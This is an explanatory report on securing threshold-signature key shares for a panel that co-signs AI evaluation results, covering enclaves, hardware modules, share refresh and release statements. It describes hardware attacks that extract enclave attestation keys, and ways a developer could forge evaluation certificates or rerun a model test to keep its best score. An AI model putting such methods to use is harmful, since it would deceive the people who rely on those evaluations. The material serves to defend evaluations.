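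On 7 July, somebody moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. The analysis firm Chainalysis thought either an outside hacker or an insider could have done it, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court awarded Fantom about $2.2 million. But Multichain did not take part, so the court relied mainly on Fantom's version of the facts and made no finding on whether that version was right.

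One arrest locked out the legitimate signers, and the thief, whoever it was, may have needed only a single login to take the money.

An evaluation panel could make the same mistake less obviously if three member organisations rented servers from the same cloud company, hired the same security contractor or installed the same signing program with automatic updates. The parties can list everyone with administrator rights, including suppliers, and check that no one on the list could reach t shares.

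### Offline machines

The cheapest safe place for a share is a computer that never connects to a network. Remote attackers can't reach it, so a thief has to enter the room or put malicious software on whatever carries messages to the computer. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes such a machine as less agile than a cloud service, but an organisation that approves only a few results a month can accept that.

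An offline machine can run any signing software. Varlakov's *A FROST Library Called Givre* describes one of the open-source libraries for FROST, released by the wallet company Dfns. Someone has to carry messages to and from the machine twice for FROST and once for threshold BLS, for instance as QR codes.

The party should do both FROST rounds in one sitting to keep its nonces out of backups. It should also turn off hibernation, which copies working memory to disk. If the party starts the machine from a read-only disc, as the Belgian election trustees did, the program has nowhere to save the nonces.

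### Hardware security modules

Malware on a server connected to a hardware security module can't copy the key inside the module. But if it obtains the server's login details, it can use the module to sign any message, because the module generally doesn't check the content of what it signs.

When CalyxOS (2026), which makes a phone operating system, redesigned how it signs its software, it considered modules ranging from Amazon's cloud service and enterprise appliances from Thales and Entrust to the more affordable Nitrokey NetHSM and small dongles such as the YubiHSM 2. Many were secure enough but too expensive, too hard to get or not open enough to audit. The project chose to start with a simpler module-based setup.

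Some modules support BLS. Securosys announced in *Ethereum 2.0* that its Primus modules can generate and store BLS keys and sign with them, a feature intended for Ethereum validators. Securosys' *Primus HSM Supported Algorithms and Functions* (2024) cites versions 02 and 04 of the BLS draft. The current version is 07, so a panel should test that its checking program accepts the module's signatures. Italy's cybersecurity agency certified recent Primus firmware in February 2026 (Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, *Rapporto di Certificazione*, 2026). Such certificates apply to a defined set of functions, and a buyer should ask whether BLS is among them.

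A module made for ordinary BLS could probably hold a threshold share, because the party's partial signature, M^(s_i), is an ordinary BLS signature made with the share as its key. But a key that the module picks at random will not lie on the group's line, so the party has to run the key generation protocol on another computer and import its share into the module.

Securosys offers key attestation, a statement signed by the hardware module that it generated a key and that the key has never left the module. A party to a multi-signature could publish this statement as evidence about its own key, but a party that imported its share could not. This is a good reason to prefer multi-signatures if everyone wants to use hardware modules.

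FROST is harder to run inside a module. No commercial module appears to support it directly, although vendors keep adding functions and some let customers load their own code. A module's ordinary Ed25519 function can't be used instead, because it generates its own nonce and derives the challenge from that nonce alone. Without FROST support, the module can only store the share and release it to a program on the server for each signing, where malware could copy it.

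A party that loads its own FROST code into a module should keep the nonces in working memory and out of the module's backups.

### Enclaves as a place for shares

A secure enclave can run ordinary programs, so it can handle both FROST and BLS. Blockdaemon, for example, includes BLS in its threshold-signing software. An enclave should protect a share from malware on the rest of the machine and from the cloud company's staff.

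An enclave can also show the other parties what program holds the share. AWS describes how two co-signing programs, each in its own enclave, can check each other's signed software hashes against an approved list before they sign. If the programs communicate through an untrusted relay, each enclave's signed report also includes a hash of the message, which shows that the message came from the approved program. The parties can require k of n authorised people to approve any new software hash. An evaluator could then confirm that the developer's program deletes its nonces after use. The evaluator couldn't confirm this if the developer kept its share on an offline laptop in its own office.

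Restarting an enclave clears its memory, so the risk comes from nonces that the program saves outside the enclave, even in encrypted form. Whoever runs the machine can copy the saved nonces and give them back to the program after it has used them, and the encryption does not reveal that the copy is old. A FROST program in an enclave should therefore never save its nonces.

### SpliTEE

Enclaves, known technically as trusted execution environments (TEEs), can also make threshold signing faster. *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (Haller, Leinweber and colleagues, 2026) presents SpliTEE, a software library with two designs.

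In the common-key design, every party's enclave holds the group's whole secret key. To approve a statement, a party signs it with its own ordinary key. Once an enclave has received enough approvals, it signs the statement with the group's key. This design doesn't require Lagrange coefficients or pairings, and the result is an ordinary signature in the same family as Ed25519.

In the split-key design, each enclave holds only its own share. It produces its part of a threshold BLS signature and adds an ordinary signature to show that the part came from the enclave. The recipients check this ordinary signature instead of testing the part with pairings. They then combine the parts and check the finished BLS signature. If it fails, they try other combinations until they identify who sent a bad part. With a 2-of-3 rule there are only three pairs to try, but with large groups the search can take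 an enormous amount of computation.

Haller and colleagues tested both designs on 20 servers with Intel's SGX enclaves, for groups of 3 to 129 parties. They timed each party from when it made its part of the signature until it had the finished one. The common-key design was 20.7 to 27.5 times as fast as threshold BLS without enclaves, and the split-key design was 2.2 to 4 times as fast. Most of the saving comes from avoiding pairings, because checking one part with pairings takes about 4.5 milliseconds, while checking an ordinary signature takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

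If the enclaves work as intended, both designs enforce the threshold. If an attacker breaks a single enclave in the common-key design, they get the whole key. In the toy group, all three enclaves would hold the number 7. In the split-key design, the attacker would get one share and could send bad parts that delay a signature, but could not forge one. Haller and colleagues recommend split keys for typical uses and a common key only where speed matters most and successful attacks are especially unlikely. A common key would save an evaluation panel a few milliseconds per result, so the panel has no reason to take the extra risk.

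### Three attacks in 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that make broken enclaves a practical concern. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from Intel SGX |
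| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

The hardware uses an attestation key to sign its report on what an enclave is running. Anyone who has this key can produce a valid report for a program that never ran in an enclave.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts up and then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. In principle, a replay could restore FROST nonces that a program had already deleted.

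Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only listens. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the key within 45 minutes. With colleagues, they then extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarise in *TEE.fail* (2026). They took attestation keys from fully patched Intel machines and could pass off another computer's attestation from the AI chip maker NVIDIA as their own.

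Their method works because these servers take a shortcut when encrypting memory, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. To compute g^k for a secret number k, a signing program typically splits k into short pieces and looks each one up in a table of prepared values. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the program filled the table. When the program later read entries to make a signature, they matched the encrypted values against their record and learned k piece by piece. They needed to observe only one signing. Max He explains in *From WireTap to TEE.fail* that in the attack on Intel's attestation key, k was the nonce, from which the key follows by simple algebra. A BLS program raises M to the signing share itself, so the same method could reveal the share directly.

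One of the targets, the Secret network, resembled SpliTEE's common-key design. It is a blockchain for private computation that gives every validator's enclave a copy of one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key.

These attacks require access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner usually has. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclaves' protection, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

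*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack this way. Users can require proof that a processor is in such a data centre, or accept only particular processors. But KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to gain access, and says the attack leaves no trace. Guards also don't stop software-only attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

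### Keeping shares away from the evaluation's enclave

If the evaluation runs in an enclave, keeping the signing shares in enclaves of the same kind would let the evaluation program pass its result straight to the signing programs, but a single hardware flaw could then break both protections. An attacker could use a stolen attestation key to certify a test that never took place, and then use stolen shares to co-sign its result. The enclave's signature and the joint approval on the release would both pass every check.

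The developer may be best placed to carry out this attack if it owns the data centre, as Google did in the double-blind pilot. Its engineers already have physical access to the machines, and the attack costs less than a laptop.

A sensible rule is to keep at most t − 1 shares in any one type of device. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the developer could use an enclave, the evaluator an offline laptop and the institute a hardware module with threshold BLS. A flaw in one type would then expose one share. If the evaluation uses the same type of enclave as the developer's share, an attacker could still use the flaw to produce a false certificate, but would need a second party's approval to release it. The evaluator or the institute might give that approval if it believed the certificate, even though its own share was secure.

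### Refreshing the shares

A thief who steals one share this year may steal another in three years. The parties can make the first stolen share useless by replacing all the shares while keeping the same key. Cryptographers call this proactive refresh.

The toy shares 10, 2 and 5 lie on the line 7 + 3x. The parties add a random line whose constant term is zero, for example 4x:

| | Developer | Evaluator | Institute |
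|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Value of 4x modulo 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| New share | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, so they still encode the secret key 7. The group public key is still 13, so nothing changes for readers. For example, the developer and the evaluator combine their new shares to get 2·3 + 10·10 = 106, which is 7 modulo 11.

Suppose the thief copied the developer's old share, 10, and now steals the evaluator's new one, also 10. Combining them gives 2·10 + 10·10 = 120, which is 10 modulo 11 rather than the key.

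No single party should choose the line 4x, because it would then know how everyone's share had changed. Instead, each party deals its own line through zero, as in distributed key generation. The developer might deal 2x, the evaluator 5x and the institute 8x, which add up to 15x, or 4x modulo 11. Each party publishes g raised to its slope, so the others can check the values they receive. The evaluator, at x = 2, receives 4 from the developer, whose commitment is 2^2 = 4. It checks that 2^4 and 4^2 are both 16. If the developer had secretly added a constant of 1, the evaluator would have received 5, and the check would have failed because 2^5 is 9 modulo 23, not 16.

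Refreshing the shares does not help if the thief still has access to the developer's computer, because the thief then sees the new share too. The developer has to clean or replace the machine first. Every party also has to take part in the refresh. If the institute missed it and kept its old share of 5, it and the developer would get 7·3 + 5·5 = 46, which is 2 modulo 11, and their signatures would fail.

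The parties must destroy every copy of the old shares, including printouts and old disks, because any two of the old shares still give the key. A thief who finds last year's backups from the developer and the evaluator can compute the key as 2·10 + 10·2 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. Destroying old shares also conflicts with ChillDKG-style backups, from which a party can recompute its original share at any time. As long as two parties keep the seeds for those backups, refreshing the shares achieves little.

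### When old and new shares get mixed up

Destroying old shares too soon is also dangerous. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes a flaw in a threshold ECDSA library. Each party overwrote its old share as soon as the values it received passed the checks, but stopped and kept the old share if it received a bad value. One dishonest party could therefore send good values to some parties and bad values to others, leaving some with new shares and the rest with old ones.

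In the toy refresh, suppose the developer sends the evaluator a good value and the institute a bad one. The evaluator moves to its new share, 10, and the institute keeps its old share, 5. Together they get 3·10 + 9·5 = 75, which is 9 modulo 11 and not the signing key, so they can no longer sign without the developer. The developer has kept both its old and new shares, so it can still sign with the evaluator by using its new share, 3, or with the institute by using its old share, 10. This gives the developer a veto. Aumasson and Shlomovits point out that in a cryptocurrency wallet, an attacker could use the flaw to lock up money or demand a ransom.

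The library's maintainers added a final round in which every party confirms that it has received good values, and nobody saves a new share until all the confirmations have arrived. A panel could also repeat its test signatures with the new shares before anyone destroys an old share.

### Changing the members or the threshold

Resharing gives a new group of parties shares of the same key, with a different threshold if necessary. Each member of a quorum from the old group multiplies its share by its Lagrange coefficient and splits the product into shares, one for each new member. Each new member adds up the shares it receives to get its share of the key.

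Suppose the panel wants to admit a second institute as party 4 and move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-4. The developer and the evaluator act as the old quorum. Each multiplies its original share (10 and 2) by its interpolation coefficient (2 and 10) and gets 20, which is 9 modulo 11. A threshold of three requires curves with three coefficients, so the developer deals 9 + x + 2x² and the evaluator deals 9 + 4x + 3x². The curves add up to 7 + 5x + 5x², so the new shares for parties 1 to 4 are 6, 4, 1 and 8. Any three of these shares give the key, 7. For example, the interpolation coefficients for the developer, the evaluator and the second institute are 10, 9 and 4, and 10·6 + 9·4 + 4·8 = 128, which is 7 modulo 11.

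The new members can check that the dealers used their real shares. The developer's first commitment should equal its old public share, 12, raised to the power of its coefficient, 2. It does, because 12^2 = 144 and the commitment, 2^9 = 512, are both 6 modulo 23.

The panel now advertises a 3-of-4 rule, but any two of the three original parties could still sign without the others if both kept their old shares, and nobody can prove that they deleted a share. An expelled party that kept its old share needs only one more from a former colleague to recover the whole key. After a hostile departure, creating a new key and revoking the old one is safer.

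The group public key doesn't change during resharing, so readers cannot see from it that the members or the threshold have changed. The panel should publish a signed notice of each change. With multi-signatures, a party that suspects theft can replace its own key, and the new key appears on the published list.

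## What must a party check before it signs?

A signature ties a party to an exact string of bytes. People usually see those bytes only through a web page or program that turns them into readable text. If that software displays them inaccurately, people can approve a statement they have never seen, however well they protect their keys.

### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The coins were in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each payment. The signers used a web page supplied by Safe, which makes software for such wallets.

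In the Bybit theft, the thieves attacked the web page rather than the signers' keys. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe's finding that the thieves compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked cloud login tokens to get around multi-factor authentication. An interim report by the security firm Sygnia, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), also points to a Safe developer's machine. A second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions, according to DL News.

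Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, took apart the code that the attackers had added to Safe's page. The page worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code did four things:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different instruction.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's wallet for signing.
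4. It put the original transfer back on the record and attached the signature on the replacement.

The replacement made Bybit's wallet run the attackers' code, which swapped out the program that controlled the wallet, so the attackers needed no more signatures.

Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's page showed the signers the transfer they expected. The signers' hardware devices could have shown something different, but in a form that was hard to read. The most important change was in the operation type field, which was 1 instead of 0. In January, Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction with a 1 in that field, so even a careful signer might have let it pass. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* also reports that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device.

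Safe's server seems to have accepted a signature that did not match the transfer on record, and Safe has since added a check for this. The check alone would probably not have stopped the theft, because the attackers controlled the page and could have changed what it displayed.

All the signers relied on the same web page, so requiring three of them added little protection. An evaluation panel would have the same weakness if its members approved results through one shared website. The site could show everyone a score of 62 per cent but send their signing programs a statement with a score of 92 per cent.

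### A release statement

Suppose the panel's seventh evaluation tests whether the model refuses 500 harmful requests, and it refuses 310 of them, or 62 per cent. The release statement could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI evaluation release, version 1 | Passing off a signature on some other document as an approval |
| Model | 4e1f… | Using the result to advertise a different model |
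| Questions | b07a… | Claiming the score for a harder set of questions |
| Code | 93dc… | Claiming that a different scoring method produced the number |
| Enclave | Measurement 51c8…, certificate e62b… | Presenting a run on altered software as the agreed test |
| Result | 310 of 500 refused | Changing the number after approval |
| Release rule | 2-of-3, plan d9a0… | Counting approvals under a weaker rule or with other members |
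| Round | 7 | Reusing an old approval for a later test |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | Presenting an old result as current |

The measurement is the hash of the software that the enclave loaded. The plan hash identifies the document that the parties signed before the test. That document includes the list of members and their keys.

The round number distinguishes tests run on the same day, which the date can't do. If the parties assign the number before each run, outsiders can also notice when a round is missing. The date is only as reliable as the parties, since a quorum could agree to backdate a statement.

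Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gets the time from an independent timestamping service instead. In this design, a language model scores grant applications inside an enclave, and the enclave signs a record containing hashes of the original application, a cleaned-up version, the model's full input and its output. The agency publishes the hashes of the approved model, scoring guide and prompt beforehand, so it cannot later redefine which setup was correct. An evaluation panel could publish its signed plan for the same reason.

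The enclave's certificate also needs protection against reuse. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their published protocols lack this protection and that a real system would need it. A language model can answer differently each time, so a developer could run the same test ten times and keep the best certificate. All ten would carry the same hashes of the model, questions and code. The evaluator can prevent this by supplying a fresh random number for the one agreed run and having the enclave include that number in its certificate.

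Trask and colleagues have each party use a fresh number to check that the enclave's report on its software is new. In *ManaTEE*, an account of TikTok's open-source evaluation tool, Sun and Choi also list a fresh number among the signed items, but they explain that the report's field for this number holds a hash of the model. That hash is the same every time the model runs, so the field alone cannot show that a run is new.

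### The same facts in the same bytes

Two programs can write the same facts in different ways. In JSON, a common text format for data, one might write `{"round": 7, "refused": 310}` and another `{"refused":310,"round":7}`. The bytes differ, so the hashes do too. If the developer and the evaluator each signed their own version with BLS, the merged signature would be invalid.

A canonical encoding is a set of rules that gives the same facts the same bytes. RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* does this for JSON by sorting the fields and specifying how to write each value. The parties still have to agree on the facts. Writing the result as "310 of 500" avoids an argument over whether to round a percentage.

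Different facts must also give different bytes. If a program joined the round number directly to the number of refusals, round 11 with 62 refusals and round 1 with 162 refusals would both become 1162. Named fields prevent this overlap, which would make a signature on one result valid for the other.

SD-JWT, a format from the IETF, the internet's standards organisation, is for signed data whose holder can reveal some fields and hide others. It works without a canonical encoding because the issuer hashes the exact text it wrote, and recipients check that text without rewriting it. For example, the format's documentation shows several valid ways to write the name Möbius, each with a different hash. The issuer chooses one, and recipients use it unchanged. This is simpler if one party writes the statement and the others only read it. A canonical encoding is better for a panel whose members each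 build the statement themselves and compare hashes.

### A label for each purpose

The panel uses the same keys to sign results, plans, changes of membership and test statements. For example, the parties may rehearse with a mock model and sign a made-up score of 92 per cent to see whether the software works. If that signed statement has no label marking it as a test, someone could later publish it as a real result.

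Domain separation means marking each signed message with its purpose, so that a signature for one purpose can't be used for another. The purpose field does this in the release statement. Readers' programs must check that field too, and the IETF gives the same advice for SD-JWT.

FROST's own labels separate the hashes used at different steps of the protocol, but they don't distinguish a release from a rehearsal. One of the five standard combinations, for Ed448 signatures, also removes ordinary Ed448's option of adding an application label. The panel should therefore put its label in the message.

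A label doesn't help if another program uses the same key to sign anything it receives. For example, some login systems ask the user to sign a string of bytes chosen by the server. A dishonest server could send a complete release statement, including the label. Each party should therefore use its panel key only for the panel's work.

### Hiding a score that people could guess

The parties may want to sign a result now and publish the score later, perhaps after the developer has fixed a dangerous flaw. Replacing the score with its hash in the public statement would not keep the score secret, because there are only 501 possible results, from 0 to 500 refusals. Anyone can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

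The parties can prevent this by attaching a random value, called a salt, to the score before hashing. The IETF recommends at least 128 random bits, which gives at least 2^128 possible salts for each score, too many to try. When the parties are ready to reveal the score, they publish it with the salt. Anyone can then hash the two together and compare the result with the hash in the signed statement.

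Every hidden field needs its own salt. If the panel used one salt for both the overall score and the score on weapons questions, revealing the first would give readers the salt and let them guess the second.

The question set's hash needs a salt as well. Without one, someone with a suspected leaked copy could use the hash to confirm that it was genuine, even though nobody could guess 500 unpublished questions from the hash alone. The model's hash can usually stay unsalted, so that readers can see whether two rounds tested the same model.

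### Rebuilding the statement

The IRTF's FROST specification leaves message checks to the application. An application that restricts what parties may sign must check each message, and the specification recommends that other applications do so too, so that parties don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Its examples come from digital currency, where a party might check that a transaction has the right structure and that the people concerned intended it.

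Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a stronger check, in which signers use a separate, secure computer to calculate the hash of what they intend to sign and compare it byte by byte with the hash on their hardware wallet. The firm based its analysis on outside knowledge of Bybit's practices and warned that some details might be wrong. But investigators found that the wallet was about to sign something other than the intended transfer, so the two hashes would have differed.

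Comparing only the first few characters of the hashes is risky. An attacker can vary an unimportant part of a false statement until the first eight hexadecimal digits of its hash match. This takes about four billion tries, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

For the release statement, each party would do the following on its own machine:

1. Check the hardware maker's signature on the enclave's certificate, the measurement and the fresh random number.
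2. Compare the certificate with its own files. The developer hashes its model, and the evaluator hashes its questions with the salt.
3. Take the result from the certificate, and the rule and round number from its own records.
4. Build the statement with its own program and compare the hash with the coordinator's.
5. Sign the bytes it built, and discard the coordinator's copy.

If the coordinator gave another party a different statement, the parts won't combine into a valid signature.

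No party can check every field directly. The evaluator has never seen the model's weights, so it relies on the enclave for their hash, and the institute may have seen neither the weights nor the questions. To know which measurement to expect, a party can rebuild the enclave's software from source or rely on someone it trusts to do so. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

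If people grade some answers outside the enclave, as AVERI's staff did, the developer needs to either see the grading or accept the evaluator's count, and the statement should make clear which the developer did.

### Approving the rule or the number

The parties can approve the test before it runs, as they did in the double-blind pilot, or approve the number afterwards.

| | Before the run | After the run |
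|---|---|---|
| What a party sees | The plan, the code it may read and the enclave's measurement | The result and the certificate as well |
| What it can veto | The test | The release of the number |
| Faults it can catch | A badly designed test, or code that would leak data | A crash, a wrong answer sheet or the wrong model |
| Main danger | A faulty number comes out anyway | A party blocks a number it dislikes |

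Salted hashes allow a compromise. The enclave could first release the certificate with the score hidden, along with a count of completed questions and any error messages. After the parties checked these and signed, the enclave would reveal the score and the salt. The parties could catch a crash or the wrong model without knowing whether the score was high or low. They would probably miss a wrong answer sheet, which people often notice only when the score looks odd.

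A party must also decide whether a person or a program signs. A program can compare every byte, refuse a round number it has already seen and work equally well at any hour. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked transactions against preset rules might have prevented the Bybit theft. But a program will approve a wrong score if all the hashes match. A person may question why a model that refused 62 per cent of requests last month now refuses 98 per cent, though people who approve similar statements every day tend to stop reading them.

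If a program signs everything that passes its checks, the party in effect approved the result when it wrote those checks. A reader who sees the signature might assume that somebody looked at the number. The release rule should therefore state whether a person has to review each result. For important results, the program could check the hashes first, and a person could then read the short statement on a separate device. A panel with hundreds of routine scores could list them in one statement, so that people review and sign only once.

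A party that doubts a score can sometimes still sign. In Bicakci's design, human reviewers record their disagreements with the model's scores separately from the signed output. An evaluator could similarly approve the release of a score and publish its objections alongside it.

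## What happens when a party refuses, drops out or loses its share?

A party may refuse to sign because its checks failed or because it dislikes the result. It may also be offline or have lost its share. In every case its approval is missing, and the threshold determines whether the others can approve the result without it.

### Choosing the threshold

Under a t-of-n rule, t parties can release a result over the objections of the rest, and n − t + 1 parties can block it. Raising t therefore makes it harder to release a result without somebody's consent and easier to block one.

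| Rule | Fewest parties that can release | Fewest parties that can block | Lost shares the group can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers in the second and third columns always add up to n + 1, so a group of fixed size can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. Adding parties can reduce both risks, as moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 does, but only if the new parties are independent, because two more institutes that depend on the developer for money would mostly give the developer more votes.

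In his talk *ROAST*, Ruffing mentions two cryptocurrency groups that chose different thresholds. The Liquid network uses an 11-of-15 rule, so eleven parties must sign to move coins and five can block a payment. The exchange Bitfinex uses 3-of-6, so three parties can make a payment and four can block one.

A 2-of-3 rule lets the evaluator and the institute overrule the developer, but it also lets the developer and the institute release a score that the evaluator considers wrong. A 3-of-3 rule prevents both by giving each party a veto.

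The rule covers only the signature. Trask and colleagues report that the enclave in the double-blind pilot sent the overall scores to the evaluator. If the developer had refused to co-sign, the evaluator would still have known the scores, and only a contract could have stopped it from publishing them unsigned.

### The IACR's lost key

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of an election because decrypting it required every keyholder. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held a key, and decryption required all three keys so that no two trustees could learn the outcome or read individual votes on their own.

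One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key. The IACR had to void the election and rerun it from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as trustee, and the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures.

Benaloh and colleagues had already warned that losing any one key stops the count in such a system. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old one was meant to prevent. One suggested 3-of-5, which still requires three colluders but survives the loss of two keys.

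An evaluation panel with a 3-of-3 rule could lose its ability to sign just as suddenly, through one person's honest mistake, but this would do much less harm. The IACR's members had encrypted their votes to one key, and no new key could decrypt them. A signing key doesn't encrypt anything, so if the institute loses its share, the parties can create a new key, publish it and sign the same release statement. Their earlier signatures still verify against the old public key.

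Under a 2-of-3 rule, the two remaining parties can keep the old key and reshare it. They should do this soon, because until then each of them has a veto.

These repairs need the parties' cooperation, so they can replace a lost share but can't overcome a refusal. A party that wants to block a result without openly refusing could pretend to have lost its share. Once the others have given it a new one, it has to sign or give another excuse.

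The panel would face the IACR's problem if it also encrypted something to a shared key, such as detailed results that should stay secret until a release date. The decryption rule should then allow for lost shares, even if signing requires everyone.

### Rules that treat the parties differently

A plain threshold only counts how many parties sign. A panel might instead require the developer and either the evaluator or the institute. The developer then keeps its veto, but one of the other two can drop out without stopping the release. The panel could also require the evaluator and either the developer or the institute. Nobody could then release a score that the evaluator rejects, and the developer alone could not suppress one.

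With separate signatures, the parties write the rule for which signatures are enough into their agreement, and the reader's program applies it. If a merged BLS signature comes with a bitmap showing who signed, in the order developer, evaluator, institute, a program that requires the developer and one other party would accept 110, 101 and 111.

With a shared key, the parties have to build the rule into the shares. One way is to give some parties more shares than others. For example, the panel could create four shares with a threshold of three, and give two to the developer and one each to the evaluator and the institute. The developer then needs one other party to sign, and the evaluator and the institute together are one share short.

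Modulo 11, the curve 7 + 5x + 5x² from the resharing example has the values 6, 4, 1 and 8 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the developer holds 6 and 8, the evaluator holds 4 and the institute holds 1. Together, the developer and the evaluator hold the three shares that gave the key in that example. The developer and the institute can compute 2·6 + 9·1 + 1·8 = 29, which reduces to 7, the same key.

Extra shares can't produce every rule. Suppose a regulator joins, and the panel wants to accept either the developer with the evaluator or the institute with the regulator, but no other pair. Each accepted pair would need at least t shares, so the four parties would hold at least 2t in total. But the developer and the institute must hold fewer than t between them, and so must the evaluator and the regulator, which makes the total less than 2t.

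Nested sharing splits a share into further shares. For example, a rule might require the developer and any two of three outside reviewers. Working modulo 11, the line 7 + 3x hides the secret 7. The developer holds the line's value at 1, which is 10. A second line, 2 + 6x, splits the first line's value at 2, which is 2, among the reviewers. They hold 8, 3 and 9, and nobody holds the 2 itself. When the developer signs with the first and third reviewers, each reviewer's coefficient is the product of one coefficient from each line. The weighted sum of the three shares is 2·10 + 4·8 + 6·9 = 106, which is 7 modulo 11.

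Threshold BLS can use these coefficients directly. Schnorr signatures need more care because the reviewers also have to combine their nonces. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (2026) applies nesting to a payment network built on Bitcoin.

In 1987, Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki showed how to share a secret under any rule in which adding a party never invalidates an approval. A dealer splits the secret into random pieces that add up to it, one for each group that may not sign but could if any other party joined. The dealer gives each group's piece to everyone outside the group, so the group is missing only that piece.

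Benaloh and colleagues describe a small case of this. Three trustees sit around a table, each with a key, and the election needs all three keys. If each trustee gives a copy to the person on the left, any two trustees together have all three keys, which makes a 2-of-3 rule. The number of keys grows quickly, however, and a 6-of-10 rule would need 252. For three organisations, separate signatures and a written rule are much simpler.

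### How ROAST gets past a stalled signer

A single silent party can stall a FROST session even when enough parties want to sign. The coordinator can't tell whether that party is refusing, offline or still reading. If the coordinator starts again with a different quorum, another party may stall the new session.

The coordinator could avoid the problem by opening a session for every possible quorum at once. This takes only three sessions under a 2-of-3 rule but 1,365 under 11-of-15. ROAST, a protocol that Tim Ruffing and colleagues published in 2022, needs far fewer. It runs FROST as follows:

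1. Each willing party sends its commitments, and the coordinator adds it to a list of available parties.
2. Whenever the list has t parties, the coordinator takes them off and starts a FROST session with them.
3. When a party answers with a valid signature share, it includes commitments for a future session, and the coordinator puts it back on the list.
4. The coordinator stops as soon as any session has all its signature shares.

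Suppose the developer and the evaluator are the first to send commitments under a 2-of-3 rule. The coordinator starts a session with them, but only the evaluator responds, so it goes back on the list of available signers. When the institute sends its commitments, the coordinator starts a second session with the evaluator and the institute, and they complete the signature.

ROAST never puts a party that hasn't answered into another session, so each party can hold up only one. If t of the n parties are willing to sign, at most n − t others can stall, so ROAST needs at most n − t + 1 sessions.

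| Rule | One session for every quorum | Most sessions with ROAST |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7-of-13 | 1,716 | 7 |
| 11-of-15 | 1,365 | 5 |
| 67-of-100 | About 3 × 10^26 | 34 |

In their blog post *ROAST*, Ruffing, Jin and Nick report a test of the 67-of-100 case with the coordinator and the signers on different continents. While 33 parties tried to block the signature, the other 67 produced one within a few seconds.

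*ROAST* (2022) requires the underlying signature scheme to have one preparatory round and one signing round, expose whoever sends a bad part, and resist forgery when many sessions are open at once. FROST meets all three conditions. The willing parties must also agree on the statement, and their messages must eventually arrive, though there is no deadline.

A coordinator that stops working can still stall the signing. Ruffing proposes that n − t + 1 of the parties each run ROAST as coordinator, since at least one of them will be honest. Under a 2-of-3 rule, that means two coordinators.

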